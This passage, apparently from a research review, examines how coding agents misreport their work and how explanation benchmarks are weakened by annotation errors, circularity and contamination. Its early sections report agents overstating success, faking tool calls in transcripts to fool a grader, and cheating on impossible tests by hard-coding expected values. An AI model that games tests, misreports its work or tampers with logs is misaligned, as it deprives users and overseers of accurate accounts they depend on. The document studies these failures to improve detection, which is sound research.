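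To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they analysed 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated the task's success. Smaller shares misreported an observation (13.3%), gave a faulty technical explanation (12.4%) or attributed evidence to the wrong file or version (8.3%). Errors that users notice are over-represented, because the sample includes only claims that users challenged.

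The cases came from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back against an agent. Inaccurate reporting featured in 22.58% of them. That share grew over time, while the overall rate of pushback episodes fell. The growth was not statistically clear within editor-based or command-line sessions taken separately, so it may partly reflect the increasing number of command-line sessions, where inaccurate reporting was more common.

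### From a sentence to a checkable claim

The three studies turn a report into claims in different ways:

| Study | Claim | Evidence | Who judged the match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | The agent reviewed every file, whether stated or implied | Text from each file that reached the model | A program checked the files, and a language model judged the wording | 54.6% of all reviews were misleading |
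| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Each statement about an action or result | One matching action in the log | Rules and a language model | Reports mentioned 9.4% of actions |
| Yang and colleagues | Each checkable statement about the work | Records that fit the claim's scope, conditions and version | One author, with another verifying | 37.2% of reports had an unfaithful claim |

The percentages are not comparable. Smyth and colleagues tested one claim on demanding tasks and counted failure to mention a gap as misleading, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim in everyday work. If only explicit false claims count, Smyth and colleagues' rate is 35.9% of all runs.

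The judges also had different tasks. In the file reviews, a program had already established the facts, and the language model only had to interpret the report. Its verdicts were consistent, though not necessarily correct, with all eight agreeing for 91.1% of the incomplete reviews.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked their model to find the evidence in the log as well. When they coded 99 of its cases by hand, they judged 36% of the claims supported, while the model had marked 67% as supported. Agreement was low (Cohen's kappa = 0.185), so they draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported.

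*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found similar leniency in customer-service tasks, where the final state of a database shows whether an agent succeeded. Five language models read session records and judged whether the task was complete. None separated false claims of success from real successes with an area under the curve above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, but it only recognised wording typical of false claims, without verifying them.

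A model detects unfaithful claims better when it is told what to look for. Yang and colleagues built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra the log, the report and guidance based on their four categories. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

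### Real actions and broader claims

Overstated success was the most common problem among the claims that Yang and colleagues analysed. It is hard to detect because the agent has often taken the actions it reports. In one session, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup. It tested the plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the program that normally connects to it, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt.

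The log confirms the rebuild and the successful test. It does not show that a plugin that works with a stand-in will also work in the real program, and the assurance depends on that.

In another session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong branch. A third agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page had its own limit of 100, which overrode the new default.

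A method that looks for a matching action in the log could accept all of these reports. To find the problem, a checker has to know what the user wanted and what else must be true for the action to have the claimed effect. Sometimes that information is in the project's code, as with the page's own limit. In other cases the log can show only that the claim is unsupported, and the failure appears when somebody tries the result.

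How much an agent may infer from its actions when it reports its work is a matter of judgement. One agent reported that installing some packages had created a file. The log showed that the file did not exist before the installation and that the installation succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. The detector flagged the claim, while the annotators accepted it because such an installation normally creates the file. A stricter rule about such inferences would have raised the share of unfaithful reports above 37%, and a looser one would have lowered it.

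Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent report what it achieved, under which conditions, and what remains unchecked. For the plugin, the agent would report the result with the stand-in and add that startup in the real program was still untested. They also warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, since an agent could then do well by leaving out real progress.

### Checking actions and checking reasons

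A log shows what an agent did but not why. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent investigating a database failure. It checks the listener, the part that accepts connections, perhaps because it is working through every layer of the system in order, or perhaps because it noticed "TNS" in the error message. The command and its result are the same in both cases, so the log can't show which explanation is right.

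An agent can state its reason at each step, but Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that it may invent a coherent story afterwards. A log can contradict a stated reason or intention that implies a different action from the one recorded. For example, one agent reported searching for data in the Montreal region, but its command specified Ashburn. Confirming a reason or intention that fits the action would take an intervention, not just a log, such as removing "TNS" from the error message and observing whether the agent still checks the listener.

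The log also shows which text reached the model but not whether the model used it. In the file reviews, agents failed to report 16.8% of the planted defects even when all the evidence for them had reached the model.

### Incomplete and altered logs

Some claims can be checked only if the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers an agent that needs permission for every email it sends. If the agent's own log lists three emails, each with permission, the agent may have sent only those three, or it may have sent a fourth without permission and left it out. An independent record from the mail gateway, through which every email passes, would show whether there was a fourth.

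The same problem affects any claim that an agent did not do something. Smyth and colleagues also had to collect the helper agents' logs, because otherwise a file that only a helper had read would have looked unopened.

An agent may also be able to change a log stored in its workspace, the folder where it can edit files. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the infrastructure of the company Hugging Face. Some of the agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

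### EPISTEME's journal

In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) present a harness that keeps its journal outside the workspace, where the agent can't edit it. Before running a command, the model must assign it one of seven types, such as collecting information, testing a hypothesis or making a lasting change, and give a reason. The harness compares the files before and after the command and records what changed. If a command the model declared read-only changed a file, the harness marks a contradiction in the journal.

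An agent might turn off line 22 of a test file and then run the tests, either as an experiment or to disable a test that the code fails. If the agent declares the command a read-only experiment, the journal shows that declaration beside the changed file. The journal also flags the edit because the user has marked the test files as protected.

Bobadilla and colleagues tried the system on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Two open models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. The journal exposed 44 of these, or 90%.

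The models' stated reasons exposed all 44. One model wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of expected values to pass the tests. Comparing declared types with actual changes revealed a contradiction in only three runs, and the models had already disclosed the cheating in all three. The comparison could not have caught most of the cheating, because the agents usually adapted their code to the faulty tests with a file-editing tool, and the harness, rather than the agent, assigns the type of those edits.

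The 90% therefore depends on how openly these two models described their actions. In two of the five runs that the journal missed, the model gave only a general reason for its change, and a model that had learned to avoid getting caught might do this more often. Storing the journal elsewhere protects the record of what the agent did, but the reasons the agent gives could still be false.

The journal also records only changes to files in the workspace. That was enough in the experiment because the agents had no network access. If an agent can send messages or change files on other computers, checking its report also requires records from those systems.

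## How annotation errors and circular reasoning weaken the checks

Many annotations contain errors. Each of two radiologists rejected more than half of a sample of boxes drawn on X-rays, and 16 of 99 physics questions had faulty reference answers. Random errors lower a model's overlap score, and researchers can estimate and correct for the drop. But errors that coincide with the model's mistakes raise the score, and the same correction then makes it less accurate.

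### A correction for random errors

Suppose a model relies on the right evidence in a share $p$ of cases, and an accurate readout points to whatever the model relied on. The annotation marks the wrong place in a share $e$ of cases. If the model relies on the right evidence and the annotation marks it, the readout scores a hit. This happens in $p(1-e)$ of cases. In all other cases the readout scores a hit only by chance, with probability $c$. The hit rate is therefore

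$$H = p(1-e) + [1 - p(1-e)]\,c = c + p(1-e)(1-c).$$

With $p = 0.9$, $e = 0.2$ and $c = 0.1$, the hit rate is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.748$. At face value, the model seems to rely on the wrong evidence in a quarter of cases, when the true figure is a tenth. Even a perfect model would score only 0.82. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{H - c}{(1-e)(1-c)} = \frac{0.648}{0.72} = 0.90.$$

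Correcting the hit rate for annotation errors assumes that the readout is accurate and that the errors are unrelated to the model's behaviour. A faulty readout lowers the hit rate just as a faulty annotation does, so a low corrected rate may still be due to the readout.

The result also depends on a good estimate of $e$. If the true error rate were 0.1, the same hit rate would mean that $p$ is 0.80. An assumed error rate of 0.3 would put $p$ at 1.03, which is impossible, so something in the calculation must be wrong. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 images, the 95% margin on the hit rate is about ±0.085, and dividing by 0.72 widens it to ±0.118, even if $e$ is known exactly.

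Epidemiologists have long used the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

### When the errors coincide with the shortcut

Suppose a hate-speech classifier relies on the insult in 60% of posts and takes the shortcut of relying on a group's name in the other 40%. Annotators mark the insult in 80% of posts and the group's name in 20%, and those 20% are all posts where the classifier relied on the name too. The readout then scores a hit in the 60%, in the 20%, and by chance in a tenth of the rest:

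$$H = 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.82.$$

The correction turns this into $(0.82 - 0.1)/0.72 = 1.00$. A classifier that takes the shortcut in two posts out of five now gets a perfect score. The raw score was already too high, and the correction raised it further because it treated errors that had raised the score as if they had lowered it.

Errors can also distort a comparison between models when they affect one more than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but when a third model graded the answers, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both scores with the same error rates increased the apparent gap to 33.0 points, still in Qwen's favor. The grader was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers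 than in Qwen's, so one set of error rates didn't fit both.

Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimated gap near zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points. A better method started from a hand-checked sample of each model's answers and used the grader only to refine the estimate. Its estimate put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, the right direction but three times the true gap.

The equivalent for an overlap score is to have experts re-examine the annotations for a sample of the model's hits and a sample of its misses, without telling them which are which. In the hate-speech example, they would find that about a quarter of the hits were on a group's name.

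### Auditing masks without a perfect reference

Re-examining annotations by hand is slow. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Mask Fidelity*, use a model to screen masks in aerial and satellite images. For each mask they make two versions of the image. The "keep" version blurs everything outside the mask, and the "erase" version blurs everything inside it. A model that matches images with text then estimates how likely each version is to show the class, such as "road". The mask's score is

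$$F = P(\text{class} \mid \text{keep}) - P(\text{class} \mid \text{erase}).$$

A good mask contains all of the road, so it scores high. Cao and colleagues compared the human mask with one from a segmentation model for 10,731 image-class pairs from ten collections. The model's mask scored higher in 56.6% of pairs. This isn't an error rate, because the better mask may be only slightly better and both may be poor.

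The differences between classes are more useful. The model's mask won for 76.2% of pairs in a collection of road images, but for only 35.4% of farmland pairs and 23.5% of urban land pairs in two other collections. Cao and colleagues suggest that annotators simplify the crisp edges of roads and buildings, while farmland borders partly follow local conventions that an image doesn't show. A single error rate for a whole dataset would be wrong for most of its classes. Acceptance of the X-ray boxes also varied by class, with radiologists accepting every box for an enlarged heart and almost none for edema.

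Three experts also compared pairs of masks without knowing which was human-made. The score agreed with their majority in 81.0% of the 279 pairs that had one, but in only 70.5% for land cover such as farmland. The score is also poor at detecting masks that are too large. It ranked the original mask above a shifted copy in 82% of cases but above an enlarged copy in only 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The audit can therefore help choose which masks an expert should look at first, but it can't supply $e$ by itself.

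### Using a human ceiling

Agreement between people helps to show whether a low score is due to an ambiguous task, but it is not the highest score a model can reach. Suppose a second annotator also marks the wrong place in 20% of cases, independently of the first. Scored against the first annotator, the second has a hit rate of

$$c + (1-e)^2(1-c) = 0.1 + 0.64 \times 0.9 = 0.676.$$

The model in the first example scored 0.748, above the human ceiling, even though it relied on the wrong evidence in a tenth of cases. This was possible because a single annotator was wrong twice as often.

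One can also use this formula to estimate $e$ from the agreement between two annotators, but only if their errors are independent. Annotators who follow the same bad instruction will make the same errors, which raises their agreement and makes the estimate too low.

The ceiling and the model's score must also measure the same thing. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), 93.4% of a model's ratings of scientific figures were within one point of the average human rating, while two people's ratings were within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The paper warns that the two percentages are not comparable. An average varies less than one person's rating, so it is easier to match.

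*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. A model's ratings of 168 images correlated at 0.698 with the average of four people's ratings, while each person's ratings correlated at 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three. The comparison still slightly favors the model, because an average of four ratings is steadier than an average of three.

Another precaution is to use different annotators for the ceiling and the score. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) divides each item's annotators into two groups, calculates the ceiling from one and scores the classifier against the other. If a classifier still beats the ceiling, the paper treats this as a warning of a mistake, such as leaked test annotations, rather than as superhuman performance.

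*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that agreement with human labels can also serve as a minimum for a model's true accuracy, provided that when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to make the same mistake. The hate-speech example breaks this condition because the classifier shared all of the annotators' errors. As a result, its hit rate was 82%, even though it relied on the insult in only 60% of posts.

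### When annotators disagree for good reasons

*Counting on Consensus* (2026) points out that disagreement between annotators can reflect real ambiguity rather than error. HateXplain's annotators often chose different but defensible words.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) separates annotation errors from genuine disagreement. Four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. In a second round, they judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counts as an error only if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation, so two conflicting labels can both be kept.

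Annotators' differences can also be consistent. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), models were asked to write explanations that a particular annotator might have given. One evaluator found 27.0% of them plausible for that annotator when the model was only prompted, and 45.5% after it was trained on the annotators' differences. If part of the variation is predictable, it is a mistake to treat all of it as random error in the formula above.

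When several annotations are valid, a model should get credit for matching any of them. Otherwise, if half the annotators mark one valid region and half mark another, a model that always relies on the first region would score about 50% even though that region is valid. Giving credit for any match also raises the chance baseline. If random pointing hits each region 10% of the time and the regions don't overlap, it hits one or the other 20% of the time.

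Sometimes raters agree so little that no correction can help. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how faithful a model's reasoning was to the evidence it had received. Ten people rated 30 items in Korean, and three rated 200 items in English. Agreement was close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of at most 0.018. One rater of the Korean items reported an unsupported claim in every item, while another rater reported one in only 5% of them.

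Two people took part in both studies, and their average ratings differed by 0.80 and 1.40 points from one study to the other. Shin takes this as evidence that even one person's standards are unstable. But the studies also differed in language, dataset and items, so the material may explain the change in ratings. The published averages also imply that these two were the harshest and the most lenient of the Korean raters, and that their averages were closer together in English (2.77 and 3.28) than in Korean (1.97 and 4.68).

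The wording of the question probably affects agreement. When the English raters only had to say whether the text contained an unsupported claim, pairwise agreement ranged from 0.146 to 0.583, well above that for the five-point scale. Shin limits the conclusion to common rating practices and leaves open whether expert training or clearer criteria would help. Shin also planned to validate an automatic score against the ratings, but didn't calculate the correlation because the ratings were so unstable. The automatic score ranked methods consistently, but that doesn't show the ranking was correct.

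### Training a model on the annotation

An annotation is a weaker check when errors make it less accurate or circularity makes it less independent. Even an annotation with no errors is a poor check if the model, the readout or the annotator already had the information that the annotation is supposed to test. This happens most directly when the model is trained on the annotation.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) tried to prevent shortcuts. To create one, they added a small grey square to a corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images.

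They then marked the squares as irrelevant and penalised the network for being sensitive to them:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2.$$

Here $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ lies in a marked square and 0 otherwise, $x_{nd}$ is the pixel's brightness, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the network's probability for digit $k$. The derivative measures how much a small change in the pixel would change the output. The loss also included a standard penalty on large weights. With this loss, test accuracy returned to the level of a network trained on ordinary MNIST, about 96%.

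A gradient map would now show little reliance on the squares, but this is no longer evidence that the network ignores them, because the loss rewarded maps like that. The test images are still good evidence because the penalty didn't use them and a network that relied on the squares would have failed on them. The choice of $\lambda$ raises a similar problem. Ross and colleagues warn against choosing it by accuracy on data with the same shortcut, since the shortcut raises accuracy there. They instead increase $\lambda$ until the two parts of the loss are about equal.

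*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* trains a model towards the right evidence, instead of away from the wrong evidence, by penalizing the difference between the human rationale and the attention of one of BERT's 144 heads. The table compares this model with ordinary BERT on HateXplain, using attention as the readout for both. The last three rows give the area under the curve for separating abusive posts from harmless ones.

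| Measure | BERT | BERT trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Agreement on whole stretches of text | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Agreement in ranking words | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |
| Both posts mention the group | 0.762 | 0.714 |
| Only the harmless post mentions it | 0.709 | 0.718 |
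| Only the abusive post mentions it | 0.757 | 0.835 |

The paper reports a 2.4-fold improvement in explainability on new posts, from 0.222 for the best earlier model to 0.539. The attention head therefore learned to predict which words people mark, but this doesn't mean the classifier depends more on the head. Accuracy hardly changed, and removing the highlighted words affected the output slightly less than before. The ranking of words didn't improve either, so part of the gain may come from how many words the readout selects. The paper also calls the new explanations more faithful, which fits the sufficiency score but not the comprehensiveness score.

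Training on annotations can still be useful, because an annotation can teach a model which of two equally successful rules to follow, which labels alone can't do. Ross and colleagues' network became much better at reading digits, and in a simpler experiment 50 annotated examples were enough to make a network switch rules. But after such training, agreement with the annotation mainly shows that the training worked. For example, training moved the heat maps of Baniecki and colleagues' X-ray networks into or out of the radiologists' masks with almost no effect on accuracy.

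An annotation of another kind can still test such a model. HateXplain records which groups each post targets, and the rationale training didn't use these labels. The last three rows of the table are based on them. The trained model was better at ranking abusive posts that mention a group above harmless posts that don't, but worse at telling abusive from harmless among posts that all mention the group. Both results would be expected if the rationales, which often include group names, had taught the model to rely more on those names. However, the score in the remaining row should then have fallen, and it rose slightly, so the evidence is mixed. The figures for ordinary BERT also come from an earlier study with a different split of the data, so small differences mean little. Still, a reader who saw only the overlap score would have concluded that the model had improved greatly with no drawback.

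A more direct test would be to remove the group's name from each post and check whether the answer changes. For an X-ray model trained on outlines, the equivalent would be a check against hospital records.

### Choosing a readout to fit the annotation

Researchers can fit the readout to the annotation without changing the model, for example by picking the attention head that best matches people's gaze. The rationale study above chose its layer and head partly by their agreement scores. The effect was probably small, because most of the alternatives it tried gave similar results.

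*Learning to Explain* goes further by training the readout. For each word, a small network receives 24 attention values from a fixed BERT classifier and predicts whether a person would mark the word. On HateXplain, its agreement with human rationales was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of 13 existing methods.

A readout trained this way could hide a shortcut. If a classifier relied on a group's name but people marked the insult, the readout would score better by highlighting the insult. Its training doesn't reward it for showing what changed the classifier's answer.

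The usual remedy is to choose the readout on one set of annotations and score it on another. *Learning to Explain* is stricter, training on two tasks and testing on a third. That makes the agreement score fair, but the readout has still learned to imitate annotators. To use it as evidence about the classifier, researchers would need to test it with an intervention, such as removing the words it highlights.

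### Showing annotators the label or the model's output

Annotators who know the label look for evidence that supports it. Those who see a model's answer tend to accept it, an effect that *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured with 410 online workers. The workers assigned themes, such as a speaker's reasons for getting vaccinated, to quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

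The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 score of 0.47 when compared with labels from workers who saw no suggestions, and 0.79 when compared with labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 to 19.

Some of the new labels may be right, since a suggestion can remind someone of a theme they overlooked. But the score doesn't show whether annotators were reminded of a theme or simply deferred to the suggestion. The human ceiling wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the suggestions make annotators agree with one another more. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when those labels were already highlighted on the screen. The tasks were subjective and the workers were not experts, so specialists might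 be harder to sway.

The remedy is to hide the information from the annotators. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, annotators saw only the image and a reference explanation, not the automatic score or the experimental condition. If annotators need the label to do the task, a second group can annotate a sample without seeing it, and the difference between the two groups' annotations estimates the bias.

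### Annotations from a related model

Researchers increasingly use language models as annotators, and these annotators may make the same mistakes as the model under test. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against human labels. Someone who had only GPT-4's labels would have thought Llama was much better at the task.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Choosing a strong model as the annotator can therefore make the annotations more likely to share the errors of other strong models.

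Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, the ten carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

independent judges. At the same correlation, no number of judges could carry as much information as five independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

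High agreement between models is weak evidence that their annotations are right. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, a kappa of 0.60. The kappa between people was only 0.17, and no model's agreement with a person was high enough to count as reliable.

*Learning to Explain* uses a partial remedy in which people independently marked the test sets, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote many of the training rationales. A small sample of human annotations can also show how often the annotating model is wrong and whether the model under test makes the same errors. Using an annotator from another model family is only a partial solution. Cao and colleagues got a similar pattern from each of the four judges they tried for their mask audit, but all four were trained by the same method of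 matching images with text, so they may make the same mistakes.

### Annotations in the pretraining data

A language model may have been trained on the annotations used to check it. This could have happened with HotpotQA and ERASER's film reviews, whose annotations are public. The model could then repeat the annotations when asked for its reasons, which would raise its overlap score even if it classified the reviews the same way as before.

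The simplest remedy is to annotate texts written after the model's training ended and keep the marks private. Comparing the model's scores on these texts and the public set can then show how much memorization contributed. Suppose a recent model's agreement with the marks is 0.70 on the public reviews and 0.55 on new ones. The new reviews may be harder, so the comparison should include an older model trained before the public marks appeared. If the older model scores the same on both sets, the recent model's extra 0.15 probably comes from having seen the public reviews or their marks.

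When new texts are not available, researchers can edit the old ones so that any marks a model has memorized no longer match the text, for instance by moving a review's decisive criticism to another sentence and rewording it. Masking the marked words is less reliable, because a model that has memorized the review's label can give the right answer without them.
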